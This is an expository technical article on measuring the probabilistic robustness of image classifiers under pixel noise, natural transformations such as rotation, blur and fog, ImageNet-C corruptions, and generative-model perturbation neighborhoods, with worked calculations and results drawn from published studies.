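# Measuring Neural Network Robustness over Natural Transformations and Generative-Model Neighborhoods

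## What is a perturbation neighborhood, and what does a norm ball leave out?

Probabilistic robustness (PR) is the probability that a classifier still gives the correct answer after a random change to its input. For example, a network in a car should still recognize a road sign when the camera shakes, daylight fades, or compression removes detail from the image. Adversarial robustness, the older and better-known measure, concerns the worst possible change. Both measures depend on which changes count. Researchers have mostly counted every image whose pixel values lie within a small distance of the original's. This choice is mathematically convenient, but it describes rather poorly how photographs change in practice.

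A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. For example, a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three color values scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The picture is therefore a point in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions, and changing the picture moves the point. The *perturbation neighborhood* of x is the set of changed pictures that a tester accepts as variants of x, all of which should get the same label.

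A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a vector, and a *norm ball* is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of x by that rule. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists three common norms: ℓ0 counts how many values changed, ℓ2 is straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10, contains every image whose color values each differ from those of x by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file.

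Write y for the correct label. A classifier has *adversarial robustness* at x if f(x') = y for every x' in the neighborhood, and one bad x' anywhere is enough to lose it. PR puts a probability in place of "every":

PR(x) = P[f(x') = y], where x' comes from a distribution around x.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, uses this form. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) instead compares f(x') with the original prediction f(x). The two formulas differ only when the classifier gets the unperturbed image wrong. For example, a network that calls a cat a dog under every perturbation scores 1 by Zhao's formula and 0 by the correct-label formula. PR can therefore be read as the chance that the classifier is right only if it is computed with the correct label.

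### Where the probabilistic version came from

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues objected that formal verification gives a yes-or-no answer, so a single counterexample produces a "no" without showing how fragile the network is. They proposed measuring the probability of failure instead. Their method uses an "input model" p(x), which is a probability distribution over inputs, and a function s(x) that is zero or more exactly when the network fails. The failure probability is the integral of p over the region where s(x) ≥ 0, and a value of exactly zero corresponds to a formally verified network. Uniform noise in a norm ball appears in the paper only as one example of an input model.

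Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) introduced the name "probabilistic robustness" in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, but for a slightly different property. They draw pairs of inputs from the real-world distribution and keep those within a distance δ of each other. For these pairs, they require that the outputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε. This property describes the whole network, whereas Webb and colleagues' integral can describe the neighborhood of a single image. Later work calls the pairwise property probabilistic Lipschitzness and keeps "PR" for the version around one input. A third formulation from the same period, *PROVEN*, certifies the probability that the top prediction stays the same under norm-bounded noise.

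The argument for all of these depends on who or what perturbs the input. An attacker looks for one bad input, however rare. Where there is no attacker, Mangal and colleagues point out, the inputs close to x are not equally likely, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable in practice. That is a reason to test with realistic distributions, but most work has not done so. Of the thirteen lines of work on estimating PR since 2019 that Zhao tabulates, ten perturb with norm-ball noise, two with transformations such as rotation, and one with changes to the characters of a text prompt.

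### A set and a distribution

Every PR figure depends on the set of variants that can occur and on a distribution that determines how often each one does. Adversarial robustness depends only on the set, so adding variants can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Adding variants can also raise PR, because the new ones may be easier than the old ones and may make up most of the draws.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, scored one neighborhood both ways. They cut a 224 × 224 crop from a 256 × 256 photograph and moved the crop by a few pixels, as if someone had turned the camera very slightly. For OpenCLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of web images, a random shift at a shift size of nine pixels left the predicted label unchanged 90.5% of the time. When an adversary chose the shift, the label survived on only 65.3% of the images. The photographs, the network and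 the permitted shifts were the same in both cases. (These scores compare the new prediction with the old one, as in Zhao's formula.)

For any of the neighborhoods that researchers use, we can draw a parameter t from a distribution p(t|x), compute the variant x' = T(x, t), and score the network f on x'. The function T and the range of t determine which variants are in the neighborhood, and p determines how often each one is drawn.

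| Neighborhood | Parameter t | Variant T(x, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | One number per color value, so 3,072 for CIFAR-10 | x + t |
| Rotation | One angle | x turned by t degrees, with new pixel values filled in by interpolation |
| Generator | A latent code z | g(z, x), the image that the generator produces |

A generator is the part of a generative model that turns a latent code, usually a fairly short list of random numbers, into an input. The form g(z, x) comes from Wong and Kolter's *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), where they train g on pairs of original and altered images. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues use a generator with no starting image. They draw z from a normal distribution and pass g(z) to f. In *PRoA*, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) treat additive noise as a special case of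 functional perturbation, their name for T.

The distribution is defined over t, and T maps it to a distribution over images. Equal steps in angle may not produce equal changes in anything that affects the classifier's output, so calling a distribution "uniform" means little without naming the variable it is uniform in.

T also needs a precise definition, because papers use "translation" for several different operations, and a network can pass a test on one and fail a test on another. In many papers it means a cyclic shift, where the column of pixels that leaves on the right comes back on the left, which doesn't happen when a real camera moves. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a convolutional network built so that cyclic shifts cannot change its output. Under crop shifts, where new scenery enters at the edge, an adversary could still change its label on 2.7% of images at one pixel and 12.3%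 at nine. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) also tests crop shifts, and adds shifts of a fraction of a pixel, which need interpolation.

### Where uniform samples fall

Points drawn uniformly from a ball around x cover near and far distances roughly evenly in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions almost all of them lie close to the ball's edge.

The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so a ball with the same center and 99% of the radius contains 0.99^d of the volume. That share is 98% for a disc and about 4 in 10^14 for CIFAR-10, where d = 3072. A tester drawing a million uniform samples a second would need around ten months, on average, to get one from that inner region. Half of all samples lie beyond 99.98% of the radius.

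Uniform samples from an ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube, also have nearly constant ℓ2 length. If each value changes by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the average squared change is ε²/3, and the typical ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation is ε√(d/3). With ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, this is 32 × 8/255, or about 1.0, and nearly all samples fall within 3% of that. PR over such a ball is in effect a score at one noise level, because sampling almost never draws the milder perturbations in the ball.

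The directions of the samples matter even more than their lengths. Suppose a linear classifier has a flat decision boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from x. An adversary can reach it with a perturbation of length 0.1 aimed straight at the boundary. Random ℓ∞ noise is ten times as long, but it spreads over 3,072 directions, and if the classifier draws on many pixels, the component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only about 0.018. The noise crosses the boundary only when that component exceeds 5.5 standard deviations, which happens roughly twice in a hundred million draws. PR is therefore almost exactly 1, even though a tiny deliberate perturbation can change the classifier's prediction.

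Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved the general version in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. For a linear classifier with a typical orientation, random noise must be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order √d to change the label with some fixed small probability. The result extends to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to x, and measurements on VGG-19, an older image network, agreed with it. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, though constants can make the actual factor smaller. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports a factor of at least 15 for a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions, where √d is 50. Even with the smaller factor, a good part of a high PR over a norm ball comes from the geometry of the space rather than from the network.

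### What lies outside the ball

A small shift or change in lighting can move an image far outside a norm ball, even though a person still sees the same object. If a CIFAR-10 image shows a white post running from top to bottom on a black background, shifting the post sideways by one pixel turns 32 pixels from black to white along one edge and 32 from white to black along the other. This changes 192 color values by the full amount of 1. The ℓ∞ distance is therefore 1, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255, and the ℓ2 distance is √192, or about 13.9, compared with 1.0 for the noise. The numbers would be smaller for a real photograph, which has softer edges, but shifting any sharp outline still takes the image well outside the ball. Adding 0.1 to every value, a modest brightening, moves the image more than three radii in ℓ∞ and a distance of 5.5 in ℓ2.

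Networks do not always give the same output after a small change to an image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that a fixed one-pixel change, not chosen to cause errors, altered the output of then-modern networks about 30% of the time. Newer models seem to do better, though differences in test protocols limit the comparison. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, changed its predicted class on 2.4% of random one-pixel shifts. Brightness changes can do more damage. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report that an attacker who picks brightness changes of up to 40% at random lowers an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

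Making the ball bigger does not help. An ℓ∞ ball wide enough to reach the shifted post has radius 1 and contains every possible image of every class. An ℓ2 ball of radius 13.9 is more selective, but a uniform sample from it is heavy static, with each value off by about a quarter of the full brightness range, and has effectively no chance of resembling a shifted post. A small ball leaves out variants that belong, such as the shifted post, and can also include images that do not. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a perturbation with a small norm can remove an important edge and change what a person sees, and that images from two different categories can lie very close together.

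Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* that natural variation is large along a few directions in pixel space and negligible along most, while standard Gaussian noise is equally strong in all of them. Their method keeps the form x + t but changes p(t|x). It finds the 500 training images nearest to x, measures how much those images vary in each direction, and draws noise in proportion. On recognizing smiles in celebrity portraits at noise setting 0.5, a classifier was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 92% of test images, compared with 45% with ordinary noise. This comparison favors the method more than it appears to, because the same setting does not mean the same amount of noise. Their method multiplies the setting by the spread of the neighboring images, while ordinary noise multiplies it by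 a fixed spread of 1 in every direction. The neighbors are also other photographs, chosen without regard to label, so some of the directions in which they differ may turn a smile into a frown.

### When pixel noise is the right model

Sometimes a disturbance acts on each pixel separately, and noise in a ball then describes the physics. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of rounding, which happens when software stores an image with fewer brightness levels. Engineers often model the rounding error as uniform within half a step and unrelated to the picture, which is exactly ℓ∞ noise. The theory predicted quite well how coarse the rounding could get before it changed VGG-19's prediction, and most images kept their label at 3 bits. Shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light at a sensor, should be modeled as Gaussian noise whose strength depends on the pixel's brightness.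 In both cases, the tester can measure the noise level on the device instead of guessing a radius. These models fit less well after compression or other processing that correlates the errors of neighboring pixels.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a vibrating car camera, whose pictures come out rotated or blurred, with thousands of pixel values changing together. For such disturbances, researchers build neighborhoods in three ways other than the norm ball. They apply corruptions, which are degradations such as blur, fog or compression at a chosen severity. They use parameterized transformations, in which a few numbers, such as an angle and a shift, determine the whole change. They also sample from generative models, which can produce variation that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as how the shadows in a room move when a lamp is moved.

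## How do image corruptions and parameterized transformations define a neighborhood?

To build a neighborhood from a transformation, a tester chooses the function T, its parameters, their range and a distribution over that range. For a tilted camera, the range might be 30 degrees either way, with every angle equally likely. The function usually comes from geometry or optics, but the range and the distribution are harder to justify.

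### Formulas for the standard transformations

A rotation by θ moves the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the center of the image, to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ, v' = u sin θ + v cos θ.

The new positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so software usually works backwards. For each output pixel, it finds the point in the original that would land there and mixes the four pixels around that point. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from column i to the next column, and a fraction b of the way from row j to the next row, bilinear interpolation gives the value

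(1 − a)(1 − b) x[i, j] + a(1 − b) x[i + 1, j] + (1 − a)b x[i, j + 1] + ab x[i + 1, j + 1].

Rotating a digital image blurs it slightly, because a point halfway between four pixels gets their average. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which the tester has to fill, often with black.

Contrast and brightness adjustments change each pixel value x to x' = ax + b, clipped to [0, 1], where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. Some software instead adjusts contrast with m + a(x − m), where m is the image's average value. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the first formula turns an all-white image mid-gray, while the second leaves it white.

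Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

x'(u, v) = Σ w(i, j) x(u − i, v − j), with w(i, j) proportional to exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²).

The weights add up to 1, and σ sets the width of the blur in pixels. Li and colleagues use the squared width σ² as their parameter and allow values up to 36, so σ can reach 6. Drawing σ² uniformly from this range gives a blur wider than 3 pixels three-quarters of the time. Drawing σ uniformly from 0 to 6 gives such a blur only half the time, although both methods can produce the same images.

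A composition applies one transformation to the output of another. Rotation followed by brightening is T(x; θ, b) = R(x, θ) + b, where R is the rotation above, with values again cut off at 0 and 1. The order matters because brightening after the rotation turns the black corners gray, while brightening before it leaves them black. The tester also needs a joint distribution over θ and b. Drawing them independently is simple, but it assumes a tilted camera is equally likely in the dark and in daylight.

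### ImageNet-C and its hidden distribution

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard family of corruptions, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They start from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and apply 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
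- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five fixed severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruption also varies randomly within a severity, so no two images get the same fog. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the noise images combine noise with compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, and supply four others for tuning.

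Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The plain average that *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports is

avg = (1/75) Σ E(s, c), summed over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities.

If a tester picks a test photograph, one of the 15 corruptions and one of the five severities, each uniformly at random, the chance that the classifier is right is 1 − avg. So the ImageNet-C average is a PR score, averaged over photographs, with a sampling distribution that puts equal weight on each corruption and on five points along each severity scale. Under this distribution, a fifth of all images are noisy, frost is as common as a change in brightness, and the harshest fog is as common as the mildest. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency, but they did not measure those frequencies.

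Their headline score is slightly different. It divides the classifier's total error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to allow for some corruptions being harder than others:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums over the five severities.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the later ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Dividing by AlexNet's error produces the same rankings as drawing each corruption with probability proportional to 1 / (AlexNet's error on it). The mCE therefore also ranks classifiers by a PR score, but one that gives more weight to the corruptions AlexNet handled well.

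This can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose there are only two corruptions, on which AlexNet's error is 40% and 80%. Classifier P has errors of 20% and 60%, and classifier Q has 30% and 45%. Q has the lower average error, 37.5% against 40%, but P has the lower mCE, 62.5 against 65.6. The baseline therefore affects the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, which is true if the purpose is only to put the numbers on a similar scale.

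Both scores count ordinary mistakes as well as fragility, because an image that the classifier gets wrong before corruption usually stays wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, which subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones before dividing the classifier's result by AlexNet's. ResNet-50's relative score is 105.0 because corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's, although ResNet-50 was more accurate throughout.

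The severity numbers are not comparable across corruptions either. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested a method that outputs a set of candidate labels, with its threshold set on clean images. At severity 5, the set contained the correct label for 74.6% of brightness images and 5.3% of contrast images. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this for six new sensor and transmission corruptions. The researchers tuned the severities so that standard measures of image similarity fell in about the same range as for ImageNet-C, but at severity 5 the new corruptions were still often harsher, so corruptions that change images by similar amounts can differ in how hard they make them to classify.

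### Corruptions that use the geometry of the scene

ImageNet-C applies its formulas to a flat picture. Its motion blur smears a distant mountain as much as a nearby fence, though from a moving car the fence would smear far more. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. For fog they use the standard optical model:

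I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)).

Here x is a pixel position, R the clear image, A the light scattered by the fog, d the distance to the object at that pixel, and β the density of the fog. The share t of the object's light that reaches the camera shrinks with distance, so a far building fades before a near one. The defocus corruption splits the scene into layers by depth and blurs each layer according to its distance from the plane in focus. A full 3D model of a room also makes it possible to move the camera until a plant hides part of a fridge, whereas older tests would paste a blank square over the fridge.

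Most photographs come without depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used a neural network to estimate depth for ImageNet. On scenes with known depth, a model's errors on images made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth. To test realism, they compared their defocus with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program. The errors correlated at 0.80, higher than for the flat version of defocus. This is decent evidence that their defocus reproduces the After Effects version, but After Effects images are synthetic too, so the check doesn't show that either matches a real lens.

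On ImageNet, classifier rankings were broadly similar under the flat and 3D corruptions, with some exceptions. For example, the training method ANT beat another, AugMix, on the flat corruptions, but the two did about equally well on the 3D ones.

### Random draws and the worst of a grid

Rotations and shifts have so few parameters that a tester can search for the worst case almost by brute force. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. They scored classifiers on one random transformation per image, which estimates average PR, and on the worst of 775 combinations, from a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles.

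| Data and training | Unchanged images | Random draw | Worst of grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
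| ImageNet, trained on the worst of 10 draws | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, training with random transformations raised PR by about five points and worst-case accuracy by less than two, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random draws improved both robustness scores without that loss. Robustness in a norm ball helped little against transformations. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 58.3% on random draws and 6.0% on the grid.

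Average PR and adversarial robustness are the ends of one scale. If an image has PR equal to r, the classifier is correct on all of k independent draws with probability r^k, so accuracy under the worst of k draws is the average of r^k over images. This is average PR at k = 1, and as k grows it approaches adversarial robustness over the transformations the draws can reach. For the standard ImageNet network, accuracy was 63.4% at k = 1 and 47.8% at k = 10. If every photograph had had r = 0.634, only about 1% would have been classified correctly on all ten draws. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the photographs, while many others almost never fail, which average PR does not show. Accuracy also fell in the brightness test by Li and colleagues, from 31.6% with 10 random tries per image to 19.6% with 100.

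These experiments used older networks, and later work has mostly refined the method. Attacks that follow the gradient work well in a norm ball, but here they lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 63.1%, no better than a single random draw. The angles that fool a network form separate patches, and a search that moves in small steps gets stuck between them. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most errors, but a grid with angles two degrees apart can still miss a narrow patch. For rotation alone, Li and colleagues ruled out such misses by proving that their specially trained ImageNet classifier is correct at every angle within 30 degrees on 30.4% of test images. The classifier stayed correct on 37.8% under random search, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the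 two figures. The gap between random and worst-case shifts also persists in newer models, such as the OpenCLIP model that Shifman and Weiss tested.

The rule for filling empty corners also affects the score. When Engstrom and colleagues put each ImageNet photograph on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation cut anything off, a standard network trained on such images scored 46.6% on randomly drawn transformations, down from 63.4%. A report of PR under rotation should therefore give the fill rule along with the angles.

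### How testers choose the range

Many ranges are conventions. Engstrom and colleagues chose 30 degrees and 10% to keep the images visually similar to natural ones, and Li and colleagues also used 30 degrees for rotation. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, requires each corruption to change a measurable property of the image steadily as severity rises. Its levels run from mild to severe, but the paper states that they don't match any real incident. Such ranges are fine for comparing two networks under the same conditions, but they give no reason to think that the resulting PR applies to a particular camera or site.

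Physical measurements can provide that link. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, describes noise by quantities an engineer could measure on a sensor, such as the fraction of stuck pixels, which it sets between 0.005% and 0.03%. Fog can also be described this way. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance at which 5% of a beam's light remains, so β in the fog formula is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 meters, 74% of the light from a car 10 meters away reaches the camera, compared with 22% from a car 50 meters away. If the depth map is in meters, a tester could use local weather records to estimate the range of β and how often each value occurs.

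Hu, Salay and colleagues based the range on what people can still recognize. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), they showed about 2,000 people photographs with eight kinds of transformation, each photograph for 200 milliseconds, and asked whether there was a car. They measured the change in each image as 1 − VIF, where VIF is a standard image-quality score that equals 1 when nothing is lost. They sorted the images by this measure and looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. On ImageNet photographs, people tolerated a change of 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.48 for color jitter.

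The resulting neighborhood is different for each photograph, because the same increase in brightness can make the car easier to see in a dark picture and wash out a bright picture. Hu and colleagues therefore draw parameters uniformly and keep only the draws whose measured change is within the limit. ImageNet-C's brightness changes exceed these limits, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of them. Hu and colleagues require a network to be as accurate over the whole tolerated range as on the original images. None of the 13 networks they tested met this requirement, though some came close.

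There are two problems with using these limits elsewhere. Telling a car from anything else is much easier than naming one of 1,000 classes, so the tolerated range for ImageNet's full task is probably narrower. The limit also depends on the size of the experiment. With fewer participants, a drop must be larger to count as significant, so the tolerated range grows. Hu and colleagues collected five answers per image for 1,000 pairs of images per transformation, a reasonable number but too few to detect a small decline. They also say uniform sampling is an assumption, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

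### When the label stops being true

All of these scores assume that the label of x is also right for T(x, t). At high severity, this can fail. An *out-of-class sample* is a transformed or generated image that no longer shows the class it is labeled with. If a share q of the draws are of this kind, the measured score is

(1 − q) × PR on valid images + q × agreement with the old label on invalid ones.

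Suppose half the images at severity 5 are unrecognizable. They make up a tenth of all ImageNet-C draws, so a classifier that got every recognizable image right and every other image wrong would score 90%. If it also guessed "boat" whenever it detected a patch of blue water, it would score higher on some images where the boat itself can't be recognized.

*SWORDBENCH* (2026), by Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, tests methods for editing a vision model's internal representation of an image. It omits severity 5 because the strongest corruptions often hide the object. In contrast, *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which studies networks that adjust themselves while in use, follows earlier work and reports tests only at severity 5. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5 to deliberately create images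 whose labels are in doubt.

The decision to drop severity 5 seems at odds with Hu and colleagues' finding that people can still recognize cars under stronger noise than ImageNet-C contains. Both may be right, since a car is easier to make out through noise than the features that separate two dog breeds. But Zaigrajew and colleagues chose their cutoff by looking at examples, while Hu and colleagues measured recognition, so the case for always dropping severity 5 is fairly weak. A separate limit for each corruption, checked with people on the actual task, would remove fewer valid images.

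Labels that record positions sometimes have to move with the image. Crowd-counting datasets mark the position of every head, so *CrowdCC* has to transform those marks as well for some of its 23 corruptions. A class label has no position, but it can become wrong if a shift pushes a small object out of the frame.

### What a formula cannot express

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light compression. In real conditions, corruptions occur together. At dusk, for example, a camera gets less light, so sensor noise grows and the longer exposure adds motion blur. A tester can compose darkening, noise and blur, but no image formula gives the probability of each combination. The five fixed severity levels are easier to improve on, and some newer tests draw severity from a continuous range.

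Other changes have no usable formula. A maple's leaves change between June and October, and a face ages over ten years in ways that depend on the person. Rotating, blurring or relighting a photograph cannot produce either change, because the new image contains details that were never in the original. Kar and colleagues met a small version of this problem when they simulated camera motion from a single photograph. The moving camera exposed parts of the scene hidden behind objects, and they had to use an inpainting method to fill the gaps with plausible detail.

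## How does a generative model turn latent codes into a neighborhood?

A tester can use a generative model to make image changes that no formula describes. A generative model is a neural network trained on example images to produce new ones that resemble them. Similar latent codes usually give similar images, so the tester can find a code for a photograph, change it slightly and pass it to the model to get a variant.

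An encoder maps an image to a code, the reverse of what a generator does. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder and the generator are trained together. The encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes, and training keeps that distribution close to a fixed one so that codes drawn at random from the fixed distribution also give plausible images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Most GANs have no encoder, so the tester has to search for a code that reproduces the photograph.

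### Two definitions of a learned perturbation set

Wong and Kolter give the generator the original image x as well as the code z, so the code only has to describe the change. Their *learned perturbation set* is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This is again a norm ball, but in the latent space. The generator g maps it to a set of images that may be far apart in pixel values.

The second definition adds the sampling distribution that PR needs. The code z comes from a truncated Gaussian, which is a normal distribution cut off at radius ε.

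(Formally, Wong and Kolter also add normal noise to every color value of g(z, x), with a standard deviation of 1, so that each possible image has a likelihood. When they train and test classifiers, they use g(z, x) itself.)

### Training on pairs of images

The training data are pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room with the lamp moved. Wong and Kolter train a conditional VAE, which has three networks:

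- The prior network receives only x. It outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each latent dimension, which together predict where the codes of changed versions will lie.
- The encoder receives both x and x̃, and outputs a mean μ(x, x̃) and a spread σ(x, x̃) for the code of this particular change.
- The generator receives x and a code z drawn from the encoder's distribution, and tries to reproduce x̃.

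Leaving out a constant, training minimizes

½ E‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² + KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. If the encoder has mean μ₁ and spread σ₁ in some dimension, and the prior has μ₂ and σ₂, that dimension contributes

½ [σ₁²/σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/σ₂² − 1 − log(σ₁²/σ₂²)].

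Without the KL term, the encoder could put the code for "lamp on the left" anywhere in the latent space, and codes drawn from the prior might produce nonsense. In practice, the KL term's weight relative to the reconstruction term needs tuning, and Wong and Kolter set it to only 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

The prior also sets the shape of the neighborhood. Wong and Kolter draw a vector u from a ball of radius ε and compute z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, dimension by dimension. The ball is the same for every photograph, but μ(x) and σ(x) give each photograph's region of z values its own center and proportions. To choose ε, they encode pairs held out of training and take the smallest radius that contains all the encoder's means. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, which could leave out real changes.

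### What Wong and Kolter prove

They propose two criteria for a good learned set. The *necessary subset* property holds for a pair (x, x̃) with error δ if some image in S(x) is within distance δ of x̃. Worst-case tests need this property so that they don't miss real changes. The *sufficient likelihood* property holds if the sampling distribution gives x̃ an average likelihood of at least δ. This matters for PR because a random test should draw images like x̃ reasonably often.

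Theorem 1 concerns the necessary subset property. Let D be the average squared reconstruction error for a pair, r the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, and K_i a bound on twice the KL divergence in latent dimension i. Then there is a code with

‖u‖ ≤ Br + √(ΣK_i) and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ D / (1 − α),

where B depends on how much the encoder's spreads can exceed the prior's.

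At least one code within r of the encoder's mean must give an error of at most D / (1 − α), because otherwise those codes alone would push the average above D. The KL divergence limits how far the encoder's distribution can be from the prior, and therefore how far that code can be from the prior's center.

Theorem 2 bounds the average squared error over random draws from the truncated prior by D·H / (1 − α), where H grows exponentially with r and the K_i. In the proof, H includes a factor of at least exp(2r√K_i) for every latent dimension. The CIFAR-10 network described below has about 500 latent dimensions and an average KL divergence of 69. If r is about 22, the radius that holds half of a 500-dimensional normal distribution, H is more than 10^150. The squared distance between two CIFAR-10 images cannot exceed 3,072, so the bound does not constrain this network's error.

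Both bounds tighten as the reconstruction error and the KL divergence approach zero, but the two usually can't do so together. When the KL divergence is zero, the code contains no information about x̃, so the generator could reproduce x̃ perfectly only if each photograph had a single changed version. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that these limits may be unattainable in practice.

Wong and Kolter also measured the errors directly. For CIFAR-10 corruptions, the mean squared error was about 0.005 for a well-chosen code in the set, 0.029 for a random code and 0.17 for the worst code that a search found. Neither theorem limits this worst-case error. Wong and Kolter illustrate the gap with a function that has a tall, very narrow spike, whose average can approach zero while its maximum grows without limit. They don't regard a large maximum as a fault in itself, since a set of rotations also contains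 images that are far from any particular rotated image. But without a limit on the maximum, the theorems cannot exclude out-of-class samples.

### Corruptions and lighting

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used twelve of the fifteen standard corruptions, all at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. They trained the generator on pairs of clean and corrupted photographs, then trained classifiers in several ways. The last three columns of the table give accuracy when an attacker searches for the worst code within the stated radius.

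| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Three unseen corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted photographs | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On worst cases from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

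At radius 3.9, adversarial training on the learned set gives 66.1%, compared with 37.2% for training on the corrupted photographs. The paper's text compares 66% with 17.8%, but 17.8% is the second classifier's score at radius 10.2. Random draws account for most of the improvement. Searching for worst cases during training adds less than three points at radius 3.9, but twelve at 10.2.

This comparison favors the classifiers trained on generated images, because the same generator produced the test images. On ordinary corrupted photographs, they still outperform directly trained classifiers by about three points, and the gain extends to three corruptions that the generator was not trained on.

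The lighting experiment was less favorable. Wong and Kolter used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No condition counts as the original, so they trained on random pairs from the same scene. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Against the worst lighting in the full learned set, adversarial training scored 35.4%, training on the real photographs 27.1%, and training under one fixed light 14.9%. On real photographs with varied lighting, however, training on the real photographs scored highest, at 45.2%, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training and 41.5% for training on random draws from the learned set.

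In a test on handwritten digits, a model trained with one transformed copy of each digit learned rotation, scaling and shifting about as well as a model trained with unlimited copies. But for transformations like these, the exact formula is always better than a learned approximation.

### Learning from unpaired images

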